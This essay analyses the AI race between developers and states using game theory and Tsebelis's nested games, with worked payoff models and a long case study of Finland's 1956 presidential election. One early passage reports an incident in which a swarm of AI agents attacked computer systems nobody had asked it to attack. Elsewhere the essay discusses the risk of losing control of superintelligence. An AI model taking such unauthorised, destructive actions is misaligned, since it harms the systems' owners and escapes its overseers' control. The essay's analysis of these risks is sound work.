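# Nested games and apparently reckless moves in the AI race

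## Choices that look reckless and the games used to describe them

The AI race is the competition among companies, and among the governments that back or regulate them, to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Some of its leaders say the technology could do catastrophic harm, yet they speed up its development. The nested-games approach, which the political scientist George Tsebelis set out in 1990, offers one explanation for such behavior. It holds that a choice that looks irrational in one contest is often the best available given the actor's other contests. Whether this explains the AI race better than simpler accounts do is an open question, and answering it requires some terms from game theory.

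Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that building AI too fast "is reckless". He was referring to a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. He added that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm "could have caused catastrophic damage". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he conceded that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he defended Anthropic's overall strategy and called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Meanwhile, a prospectus for the sale of Anthropic's shares had leaked. The Axios reporter Zachary Basu wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that it laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and included a warning to investors about "catastrophic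 or existential risks to humanity".

The pattern is weaker among governments. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), a speech to a conference in Shanghai, China's president, Xi Jinping, said that AI must always stay under human control. He spoke of risks but not of catastrophe. In the same speech he urged countries to "seize this rare, historic opportunity" and said he wanted China's "fine steed of AI" to gallop "with both speed and stability".

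### Who calls a move reckless

A *reckless race move* speeds up an actor's AI development, or a rival's, even though the risk seems to outweigh the benefit in the race by the actor's own stated estimates. Examples could include selling advanced chips to a competitor or launching a stronger model early.

The requirement that a move be reckless by the actor's own estimates excludes many cases. Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", but he also said that people who warn of the dangers were raising "things that won't happen", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). By November he had gone only as far as the position in Reuters's headline, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). A critic may think he is badly wrong about the danger, but his policy is not reckless by his own estimates. Britain's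 prime minister, Andy Burnham, is the reverse case. He warned of a "dangerous tipping point" in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), but the measures he announced with the warning mostly concern testing, standards and cyber defense, and none plainly speeds up frontier development.

Even when a leader states the probability of disaster, an observer who wants to call the choice reckless usually has to judge how bad disaster would be compared with how good success would be. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher. At exactly 10 percent, building AI is a worse bet than nobody building it only if disaster is more than nine times as bad as success is good, because a one-in-ten chance of losing nine units cancels a nine-in-ten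 chance of gaining one. Many people would say that human extinction is easily more than nine times as bad. But the observer supplies that ratio, and Amodei, for one, would reject the label "reckless", since he wrote in November that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

The phrase "in the race" also limits a judgment of recklessness to one arena. An *arena* is a setting in which an actor plays a game with particular other players, such as an election, a party, a market or a rivalry between states. The *principal arena* is the one the observer is watching, here usually the AI race. A *linked arena* is another one in which the same move also brings the actor gains or losses. A company that launches a model early may lose something in safety, gain a little on its rivals, and gain a lot with its investors. Someone who watches only the race sees the first two effects, and may call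 the launch reckless without knowing whether the company was careless.

### A race written as a game

In game theory, a *player* is anyone whose choice affects the result, here a company or a government. Treating a government as a single player is a simplification, since its ministries and factions work against each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised October 2025), some models treat the players as parts of one decision-maker, an idea that may apply to corporations and governments because their infighting is so often public.

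A *strategy* is a plan of action. In the simplest race, each player can either hold back or accelerate. A *payoff* is a number that ranks an outcome by how much the player wants it. A player's *best response* is the strategy with the highest payoff given what the others do, and a strategy is *dominant* if it is the best response to anything they might do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

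Two players with two moves each can produce four outcomes, and each outcome is traditionally labelled with a letter. The table gives one player's payoffs, and the rival's are the mirror image.

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Player holds back | R, the "reward" | S, the "sucker's payoff" |
| Player accelerates | T, the "temptation" | P, the "punishment" |

In the general literature, holding back is called "cooperating" and accelerating is called "defecting". The exact payoffs matter little at this stage, because the order of the four payoffs is enough to tell one game from another.

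A player accelerates against a rival who holds back if T is higher than R, and against a rival who accelerates if P is higher than S. Whether R is higher than P does not affect these choices, but it determines whether both sides would be better off if they could stop together.

| Game | Order, best to worst | Prediction for a race |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T, R, P, S | Both accelerate, though both would rather that neither did |
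| Chicken | T, R, S, P | One accelerates and the other gives way, unless both misjudge and collide |
| Stag hunt | R, T, P, S (T and P may tie or swap) | Both hold back if each trusts the other to, and otherwise both accelerate |
| Deadlock | T, P, R, S | Both accelerate, and neither wants an agreement to stop |

The prisoner's dilemma is the best known of these games. A prosecutor offers each of two prisoners a deal that makes confessing the better choice whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if both had kept silent. In an AI race with this structure, accelerating is each player's better choice whatever the rival does, so a player can decide from its own payoffs alone, without predicting the rival's move or knowing what the rival wants. A promise to hold back doesn't change this by itself, because each side does better by breaking it, even if it is certain that the other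 will keep it. For an agreement to hold, it needs penalties large enough to change which choice is better.

Chicken differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that mutual acceleration is the worst outcome, worse than losing, so the best response to a rival who will not stop is to yield. Each side therefore has a reason to look unstoppable. A government that has visibly committed itself to winning may expect the other to yield, but if both governments reason this way, neither yields and both get the worst outcome.

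In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. If hunting stag stands for restraint and hunting hare for acceleration, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. Restraint depends on trust, and can require a lot of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives typical payoffs of 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare and 0 for hunting stag alone. A hunter who thinks the partner will hunt stag with probability *p* expects 4*p* from the stag and 3 from the hare, and so should hunt stag only if *p* is above three quarters. At even odds, each hunter should choose the hare, even though both would prefer to share a stag. A race with these payoffs calls for inspection and reassurance more than punishment.

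Deadlock gets less attention, perhaps because it involves no paradox. Each side would rather both race than neither. Diplomacy cannot help them unless something first changes what they want.

The players may rank the outcomes differently. Suppose that one state has prisoner's-dilemma payoffs and the other has stag-hunt payoffs. The first will accelerate whatever the other does. The second would prefer to hold back if the first did too, but it knows the first will accelerate, and it prefers racing together (P) to holding back alone (S), so it accelerates as well. Even two states with stag-hunt payoffs will race if each is convinced that the other would never hold back.

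Acceleration is poor evidence about which game is being played, because two players who both race may be in a prisoner's dilemma, a deadlock, or a stag hunt without trust. Analysts disagree over which ordering of preferences fits AI. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the answer depends on how likely and how bad a loss of control would be.

The real contest also has more than two players and more than one round. Trust is harder with more players. If restraint benefits a company only when all five of its rivals also hold back, and each independently has an even chance of doing so, the chance that all five will is one in 32. The philosopher Philip Pettit has drawn attention to an especially bad version of this problem, in which a single holdout leaves everyone else worse off than if nobody had cooperated. His main example is disarmament that no authority can enforce, and a developer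 that kept working through a general pause could do the same harm to those that stopped.

Repeated play can make restraint possible even when defection wins any one round, because each player can reward or punish what the other did before. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, of the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the pair did not always defect. Nash commented that this did not make defection irrational in a single round. AI developers also choose again with each new model, after seeing what their rivals released. But some of them think that the race has a finish line, and a player can't be punished for defecting in the last round.

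### What "rational" means

A move can be reckless in the sense above and still be rational. *Rational* here means that the actor's means fit the actor's own ends, given what the actor believes. The term implies no judgment of the ends, and the payoffs need not stand for money or self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who rationally pursue any goals at all can end up in a prisoner's dilemma. An executive who races to cure diseases sooner, one who races to get rich, and a president who wants to be remembered for it may all be choosing well by this standard. The standard applies to each actor separately, so both players in a prisoner's dilemma are rational even though neither wanted the result.

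This definition is so thin that an observer who infers an actor's payoffs from the choice itself (they accelerated, so they must have preferred it) can call any choice rational, which explains nothing. Evidence about the payoffs has to come from elsewhere, such as what the actor said beforehand or did when the incentives were different.

Three explanations of a reckless race move are worth comparing. The first, a *single-arena explanation*, uses only the payoffs of the race. On this explanation, the move looks bad because the observer has misread the game, in which accelerating is the best response. Amodei reasons partly this way when he writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. In the notation above, he thinks S is worse than P.

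In Tsebelis's approach, the observer may understand the race correctly but miss another arena, such as voters, a party or investors, where the actor gains more from a move than it loses in the race. The critic Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Amodei, called for a slower pace. Those facts show where a linked arena might be, but they do not prove that investors drive Anthropic's decisions.

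The remaining possibility is that the move is a mistake. The actor had an option that would have served its own goals better across all arenas but did not take it, perhaps because it misjudged the danger or its rival. Two governments with stag-hunt payoffs would make this error if each were wrongly certain that the other would never stop. From outside, their race would look the same as one that neither could have avoided.

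## The view that the race alone explains the choice

A government that fears AI may still have a good reason to build it. Suppose American leaders could soon build *artificial superintelligence* (ASI), a system far more capable than people at nearly all mental work, and put the chance of losing control of it at 10 percent. They also think that if they hold back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which would be just as bad for them whether China lost control of the system or used it to dominate them. Katzke and Futerman (2024) gave this example in *The Manhattan Trap*, even though they oppose a race. Building looks reckless to anyone who sees only the 10 percent risk, but by the leaders' own estimates, holding back is twice as risky. The race is enough to explain their choice, without considering voters or investors.

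Some writers think the real race is like this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country a few months behind might stay behind permanently, so any arms control agreement would be very unstable. In 2026 the commentator Hunter Ash added that nuclear deterrence is no guide, because a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them. With ASI, he argued, building and firing are the same act, and a country that kept its promise could not retaliate against one that cheated. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes both men to answer them.

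*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts a similar idea into a formula. A state's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple, ψ, of its rival's. Safety work slows capability down, so a state that pauses for safety loses security if its rival carries on, and both states cut safety to the minimum. This does follow, but mostly because the formula has no term for disaster. A state with these preferences has no reason to fear its own AI. (If ψ is below 1, two states racing at the same speed even score higher than two that wait, which is a deadlock and not a prisoner's dilemma.)

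Models in which the racers themselves lose from a disaster are a better test. They go back to *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled competing teams that could trade safety for speed. Disaster became more likely when the teams were more hostile, and sometimes when they knew more about each other's progress. Researchers have since used models to test whether a player that counts the disaster as its own loss would still accelerate.

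### A prize and a shared risk

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a simple model of this kind at RAND in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They assume that exactly one of two countries will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster pace that gives less priority to reducing risk.

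The country that develops the technology first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*, which is smaller but still positive because it can adopt the technology later. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which stands for misuse, loss of control or war. If both move at the same pace, they are equally likely to come first. A cautious country facing an accelerating one comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half.

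Here are the four payoffs, with numbers for *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25.

| Payoff | Formula | If *c* = 1 | If *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (both hold back) | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 6 | 6 |
| T (accelerate alone) | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 7 | 5 |
| P (both accelerate) | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 5 | 3 |
| S (hold back alone) | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 3 | 1 |

A country that accelerates against a cautious rival raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. Coming first is worth *A* − *B* more than coming second, so the country gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) from its extra speed and pays *c* for the danger. T is therefore higher than R exactly when

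(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If its rival is already accelerating, the country loses *c* whether or not it accelerates too, but only accelerating brings the gain from speed, so P is always higher than S. When the inequality holds, accelerating is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is larger than the gain from speed, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with payoffs ordered as in a stag hunt.

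In the example the gain from speed is 0.25 × 8 = 2. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when *c* = 1 and a stag hunt when *c* = 3. Even in the stag hunt, holding back requires considerable trust in the rival. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from holding back and 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*) from accelerating, so it should hold back only if *p* is above two thirds. In general, *p* must exceed the gain from speed divided by *c*. This threshold falls to one half when *c* is 4, and to one tenth only when *c* is 20.

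In this model, accelerating is always the best response to an accelerating rival, but only because a second racer adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations. Suppose instead that a second racer adds enough danger to lower each country's payoff by 3 units. With *c* = 1, P then falls from 5 to 2, below S, and the game becomes chicken. A country that is sure its rival will race should then hold back. The belief that a rival "will build it anyway" is therefore a good reason to race only if a second racer doesn't make things much worse.

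Abraham and colleagues also let the race run over many rounds, with some return on investment in each round before AGI arrives. If AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving in any round, an average of nine rounds of returns come first. If a country accelerating alone also earns half a unit more per round than it would if both were cautious, speed is worth 4.5 units before AGI arrives and 2 units when it does. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium only if *c* exceeds 6.5. This assumes that countries fix their pace at the start. If each can instead respond to a rival's acceleration by accelerating permanently, the threat may keep both cautious, provided AGI is probably far off and joint caution earns more in the meantime than joint racing.

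The cost *c* covers only what the two racers lose, so harm to everyone else doesn't affect their choice. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) includes this spillover, along with impatience and the contest itself, in calculating when racing is worthwhile.

### When catastrophe costs more than winning

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed model, in which catastrophe can be many times worse than winning is good. Two states choose between racing to ASI and pausing. A state that pauses stops for a time to make its work safe, and can still win. A state that wins by racing has a probability *s* of avoiding catastrophe, which the paper sets at 0.85 based on expert surveys. *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser shares fully in the benefits) to 1 (the winner takes everything). *C* is how bad a catastrophe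 would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. σ is technological uncertainty. When it is low, a small lead or a short sprint nearly decides the race.

With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, two states of equal ability each have a 50 percent chance of a safe win if both pause. If only one races, the racing state wins about 82 percent of the time, but 15 percent of those wins are catastrophes. Racing therefore raises its chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points, to 69.5 percent, and the chance of catastrophe from zero to 12.3 percent. That is worthwhile only if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

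If the rival races, a state that pauses has an 18.2 percent chance of a safe win. Racing too would raise that chance by 24.3 percentage points, to 42.5 percent. It would raise the chance of catastrophe by only 2.7 points, from 12.3 to 15 percent, because the rival was already likely to win with an unsafe system. Racing is therefore the better choice unless catastrophe is more than about 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good.

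The gap between the two thresholds is the most useful result in the model. A state could believe that catastrophe would be five times as bad as victory would be good, and still be right to match its rival, whether the rival pauses or races. Roussel and colleagues sort the possibilities into four "strategic worlds".

| World | Stable outcome | Cost of catastrophe, for equal states |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below about 1.6 |
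| Trust | Both pause or both race | About 1.6 to 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above about 8.9 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Needs unequal states |

Subversion is the unusual case. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time when both follow the same policy. With the other settings unchanged and *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader does best to pause whatever the laggard does, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard does best to race. If only danger and position in the race mattered, one would expect leaders to be more cautious than laggards, at least when their lead is comfortable.

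The thresholds are sensitive to the settings. Lowering *W* to 0.7 reduces them to about 0.8 and 5.9, and doubling σ instead reduces them to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible, but somebody always wins in their equations, so σ actually controls how much a sprint improves the odds of winning. Describing a government that thought ASI might never arrive would take a different model.

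They also argue that the perceived cost of catastrophe is rising, which would move states toward a pause. Their evidence includes the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain later that year. Both show growing concern, but *C* is a ratio, and leaders who now fear AI more may also value winning more.

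### What restraint would achieve

In both of these models, somebody still wins when both sides hold back. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* instead assumes that when both hold back, neither builds ASI and both get zero. A side that builds alone gets the winner's payoff if its AI is aligned with its wishes, and doom if not. With a 10 percent risk of doom, building alone stops beating mutual restraint when the harm is nine times the benefit, the ratio already described, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, a 1 percent risk is enough.

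How bad it would be to lose doesn't affect this comparison, because nobody loses while both sides hold back. That is a substantive reply to Ash, who thought the fear of losing made an agreement impossible unless the chance of doom was well above 50 percent. In the RAND model, the fear of losing still matters (it is part of *A* − *B*), because restraint there only makes the contest even. Much of the disagreement over whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma is therefore about whether restraint would halt the race or only slow it.

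Even if restraint means a halt, a side that fears losing more needs more trust in its rival before it holds back. If winning is worth 1, doom is worth −19 and the risk of doom is 10 percent, the game is a stag hunt whether losing is worth −1 or −5. At −1, a side should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 47 percent likely to do so. At −5, the threshold is 73 percent. A government that dreads losing to its rival will therefore find the good equilibrium, in which both hold back, much harder to reach.

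A reader of the post objected that an individual leader may not weigh the outcomes this way, since fast progress could decide whether that leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. Someone who values winning that highly could be in a prisoner's dilemma even at risks that most people would find appalling. This objection is a problem for anyone who infers a leader's preferences from the size of the disaster.

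Katzke and Futerman also conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, but for different reasons. The case for racing depends on the assumption that ASI would let its owner overpower a superpower's military. If so, they argue, a state that lost control of its ASI would be in danger, and a rival would have reason to attack before the ASI was finished. The few people in charge of it could also escape every check on their power at home. A state that expects ASI to be this powerful should therefore expect these dangers too, and prefer that nobody race. The danger of unchecked power at home explains behavior less well than the others, because the people who expect to hold that power may not see it as a loss.

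Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a race and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine, and they conclude that inspection could be far from perfect and still work. But in their own example of the 10 and 20 percent risks, holding back is the safer choice only if the chance that China builds ASI is below 10 percent, so American leaders would need to be more than 90 percent confident in China's restraint. The confidence required depends on how much better than racing the state thinks mutual restraint would be, and neither set of numbers is an estimate of that.

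Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts with the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma. The prospect of "wonder weapons" and preemptive strikes worsens their rivalry, while accumulating existential risk could create conditions for cooperation. Broadly, restraint can be rational in these models if the shared danger is great enough, but the models don't establish whether anyone in power thinks it is.

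### Fear of the rival

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take the exchange to mean that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. That is a fair reading of Hassabis's answer, but Amodei's is more ambiguous, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer that everyone stop and would worry about enforcement.

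In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms advance until they choose to stop for good, and each suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" that never will. They study a case in which each rational firm would prefer to stop if the other did. If trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. If trust is intermediate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. An endless race between two rational firms becomes unlikely only when trust is high. Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

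*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can speed up or slow down while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Firms race when risk is low and do not race permanently when it is high. At intermediate risk, either can happen. In one example with intermediate risk, a small leader slows to a safe pace, lets its rival catch up and then races again, while the rival races throughout. The leader's payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is tiny, but a firm that expects no restraint in return still has no reason to slow down. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models from each other, because a firm that cheats has longer to build a lead before anyone responds.

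Governments have further reasons for mistrust. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, considered how the United States might assure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states. A promise made today is weak evidence of what Washington would do once it had overwhelming power, and the officials who made it may have left office by then. Patell and Guest mainly worry that frightened states would attack, but they note that the same fear could push those states into more reckless AI development.

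The fear can matter even if it is unfounded. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whatever its real state.

Fear therefore lets the single-arena explanation cover a very wide range of cases. It can account for racing in a stag hunt as well as in a prisoner's dilemma, and even where catastrophe would be several times as bad as victory would be good. But the explanation now depends on what the actor believed about its rival. A leader who says "they won't stop" may have good intelligence or may just need a justification for racing, and the race will look the same in both cases.

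### When a move helps the rival

In all these models, accelerating gives a player some advantage over its rival. A single-arena explanation therefore works best when a company cuts testing to launch sooner, or a government waives a safety rule to get data centers built. Each accepts more danger in exchange for a better chance of winning.

This view has much more trouble explaining a move that damages the mover's own position. Suppose that a government in the RAND example lets its companies sell advanced chips to the rival state while both are racing, and that this cuts its own chance of coming first from 50 to 45 percent. Coming first is worth 8 units more than coming second, so the sale lowers the government's expected payoff by 0.4 units, before counting any extra danger from a faster rival. Nothing in the model offsets this loss. Calling the game a stag hunt or a deadlock doesn't help,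 because that changes only the order of the four payoffs, and the sale worsens the government's prospects whatever the rival does next.

A defender of the single-arena view could reply that the sale helps in the race. It might keep the rival dependent on foreign chips and delay its own chip industry, or the profits might pay for better chips at home. The sale might also make the rival less afraid, and so less likely to attack. Any of these could be true, and we can check them, for instance by looking at whether officials gave that reason before they decided and whether the rival slowed its own chip program. If they are false and the government sells anyway, the race alone does not explain the choice.

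Domestic politics is one possible explanation, which these models mostly leave out by treating a country as a single player. Roussel and colleagues list "nested games" among the limitations of their model, using the phrase without citing Tsebelis, and give the American presidential election as their example. They write that the ruling party is trying to keep power on a four-year cycle, which makes short-term decisions important even when they contradict the country's long-term interest.

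## The view that the observer has missed an arena

*Nested Games and Rationality*, the first chapter of Tsebelis's book *Nested Games* (1990), also starts with an election, the 1956 contest for the presidency of Finland, in which two parties seemed to vote against their own interests. The Communists turn out to have been planning for the next round. The Socialists' vote is harder to explain, and Tsebelis looks outside the contest for the reason.

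### The Finnish election of 1956

An electoral college of 300 members chose Finland's president. If nobody won a majority, the top two candidates went into a final ballot. The three relevant candidates were Urho Kekkonen of the Agrarian party, the Socialist Karl-August Fagerholm, and the conservative incumbent, Juho Kusti Paasikivi. The Communists, with 56 electors, wanted Kekkonen and intensely disliked Fagerholm. Yet 42 of them voted for Fagerholm and only 14 for Kekkonen.

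| | If all Communists had backed Kekkonen | Actual vote | Final ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kekkonen | 144 | 102 | 151 |
| Fagerholm | 72 | 114 | 149 |
| Paasikivi | 84 | 84 | (out) |

If all the Communists had voted for Kekkonen, he would have faced Paasikivi in the final. The Socialists preferred Paasikivi to Kekkonen, and their 72 votes added to Paasikivi's 84 would have beaten Kekkonen by 156 to 144. The Communists instead used some of their votes to lift Fagerholm over Paasikivi, which gave Kekkonen an opponent he could beat. They then all voted for Kekkonen, who won by two votes and stayed in office for 25 years. Voting against one's preferences in one round to get a better final result is called *strategic voting*.

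Lagerspetz (1993), in *Social Choice in the Real World*, reconstructs the election from memoirs and histories. He confirms the counts but adds complications. There were three ballots, and the split vote came on the second. Paasikivi, who was 85, entered only after the first, when the parties of the right and center brought him in as a surprise candidate. The Communists needed to move just 13 votes to put Fagerholm ahead of him. But every Socialist who defected from Fagerholm to Paasikivi would have narrowed the gap by two, so it made sense to send more. With 42 Communist votes, Fagerholm would have stayed ahead even after 14 defections.

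The plan was still a gamble. Kekkonen could count on 144 votes in the final and needed seven more. The Agrarians told the Communists that ten more were likely, but Lagerspetz thinks the Agrarians probably exaggerated on purpose. The Communists could have tolerated Paasikivi, whom Soviet officials had advised them to support. If they valued Kekkonen as president at 1, Paasikivi at 0.5 and Fagerholm at 0, the plan was worth trying only if Kekkonen had a better than even chance against Fagerholm, because voting sincerely would have brought them Paasikivi. If they had valued Paasikivi at 0.8, they would have needed a chance above 80 percent. The result was as close as it could be without a tie.

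The Communists' vote can be explained by looking ahead to the third ballot, and an observer who treats the second ballot as the whole contest will misread it. Both ballots take place in the electoral college, so none of this requires a second arena in the sense used for the AI race.

### Why the Socialists did not respond

The Socialists could have voted strategically too, but they stuck with Fagerholm. If they had withdrawn him, Kekkonen would have faced Paasikivi and lost, which is the result they wanted.

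Tsebelis explains this by the party's internal arena. The party's leaders would have had to explain to activists and voters why they were withdrawing a candidate who was doing well. Withdrawing him was the best move in the electoral college, but not once the leaders also counted the trouble it would cause inside the party.

The Communist leaders had less to fear from their own members. Kekkonen was an Agrarian, so they did not have to explain deserting a Communist candidate. Their party also practiced "democratic centralism", which requires members to obey a decision once the party has made it. This comparison is the most persuasive part of the example because both parties could vote strategically in the same election, and the difference in what they did follows from how their own members would have reacted.

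The details are weaker, and Lagerspetz calls the explanation of the Socialists' behavior "unconvincing". In every earlier presidential election they had ended up backing a candidate from the right or center, including Paasikivi in 1950, and most of their activists had opposed Fagerholm's candidacy. The Communists had run their own candidate, Eino Kilpi, on the first ballot and then dropped him. He had no hope of winning, so they probably lost little by dropping him, but it suggests that party discipline mattered more than whose candidate Kekkonen was.

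Even so, Lagerspetz thinks Tsebelis's account points "in the right direction", because the Socialist leaders were playing one game against the other parties and another among themselves. Before the vote, the party had ruled that it could drop Fagerholm only if all its electors agreed. This made some sense as a bargaining tactic. The Socialists and the Conservatives, who were then backing the independent liberal Sakari Tuomioja, both wanted to stop Kekkonen, and a party that plainly could not back down might force the other to give way. But when the right switched to Paasikivi, whom the Socialists could accept more easily, the ruling made it hard for them to do the same. Their negotiators tried at the last moment to win the electors over to him but failed.

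It is still uncertain why the electors refused. They may not have foreseen the Communists' plan. Fagerholm had 72 votes to Paasikivi's 84, so they could have expected him to drop out and leave them free to back Paasikivi in the final. Or they may have seen the danger and gambled that Fagerholm would beat Kekkonen. Some Finnish commentators suspect Penna Tervo, the Socialist politician behind the unanimity rule, of wanting Kekkonen to win and leading his colleagues into the trap. All three accounts fit the same vote count. In the first, the Socialists made a mistake, and in the second they made a bet within one arena. Only the third involves a linked arena, because there the vote resulted from a factional fight.

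### Who is wrong, the actor or the observer

In Tsebelis's view, when a choice looks bad to an observer, the actor and the observer disagree about which option was best. He sees four ways this disagreement could arise.

| Who is wrong | What has happened | What Tsebelis does with it |
|---|---|---|
| The actor | Cannot choose rationally | Sets it aside as unimportant in politics |
| The actor | Makes a mistake | Sets it aside as uncommon |
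| The observer | Takes the wrong option for the best one | Explains it by games in multiple arenas |
| The observer | Does not see all the options | Explains it by institutional design |

Tsebelis sets a demanding standard for a rational actor, who must hold no contradictory beliefs, have preferences that do not run in a circle, and handle probabilities correctly. He knows that other scholars explain political behavior by habit, jealousy or culture, but he assumes that people and institutions pursue their goals as well as they can. He defends this assumption as an approximation that works within a certain range.

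His reason for setting mistakes aside is brief. An actor who recognizes a mistake will presumably correct it, so mistakes cannot happen often.

That is plausible when the actor makes the same kind of choice repeatedly and soon sees the results. A party that picks a poor candidate for one seat can pick a better one next time. The Finnish Socialists had less chance to learn, since the man they had tried to keep out held the presidency for a quarter of a century. A developer that lost control of a very powerful AI system might have no chance to learn from the mistake.

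Even if mistakes are rare, they may be common among the choices that look like mistakes. Suppose that out of 1,000 political choices, 980 look sensible, ten are errors, and ten look wrong only because the observer has missed an arena. Errors then make up 1 percent of all choices but half of the puzzling ones. Tsebelis is writing about the puzzling choices, so the rarity of error in general is a weak reason to rule it out.

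An observer can also be wrong about which option is best without missing an arena, by misreading the game they can see. Someone puzzled by the Communists' vote makes this error, as does someone who thinks two states are in a stag hunt when they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Tsebelis leaves a gap here because he moves quickly from the claim that the observer is wrong to the claim that the observer has overlooked another game.

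### Adequate information

Tsebelis concludes that if an actor's choices look suboptimal "with adequate information", it is because the observer's perspective is incomplete. He writes that, under this condition and within the rational-choice approach, nested games are "the only explanation". He does not define adequate information in the chapter or specify who must have it.

The natural reading is that the actor must know enough about the available options, the other players and the likely consequences. Otherwise, a bad choice could simply be the result of ignorance. On this reading, the Finnish example may not meet the book's own condition. Lagerspetz concludes that ignorance "seems to have been the key factor" in the failure of Kekkonen's opponents to respond. The Agrarian party secretary reportedly contacted all 300 electors before the final ballot, while the Socialists refused to negotiate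 before election day. According to the son of the Conservatives' candidate, the Conservatives thought of the Communist electors as aliens from another planet and never tried to learn what they wanted. The Communists put off their formal decision and then shut themselves in a room until the vote. But the plan leaked, and remarks by one Socialist negotiator suggest that he expected it.

The condition may also apply to the observer, who would then have to understand the rules and payoffs of the principal arena correctly. This reading rules out misreadings of a single game and makes "the only explanation" a fair description. If the actor is rational and well informed, and the observer has understood the principal arena, then the explanation for the choice must lie in another arena or in an option the observer had not considered. The logic is sound, but it works by elimination, so anyone applying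 it to a real case has to show that the other possibilities are absent.

This is hard to show for the AI race. Nobody knows the chance that a more powerful system would escape control, and governments know only part of each other's plans. If an actor chooses rationally on poor information, its beliefs may be enough to explain the choice, and Tsebelis's argument gives no reason to assume a linked arena as well.

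### Games in multiple arenas

In the first kind of nested game, *games in multiple arenas*, the same move has consequences in more than one place. Tsebelis thinks political representation produces such games all the time. Members of parliament deal with each other and with voters. Union representatives bargain with employers while trying to keep their members' support, and national leaders negotiate abroad while facing politics at home. A concession sensible at the bargaining table may be a bad choice for a union leader whose members would revolt over it.

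The links between arenas can be strong or weak, and they change. Tsebelis gives the example of wage negotiations in a Western country, which an analyst could study in isolation in the 1960s but not after the oil shock of 1973. People sometimes design the links. Parliaments debate in public and face regular elections, which lets outside pressure in, whereas the rules for juries and supreme courts are meant to keep it out. The links can also be politically disputed, as when conservative economists want to separate markets from politics and their opponents want governments to correct what markets do.

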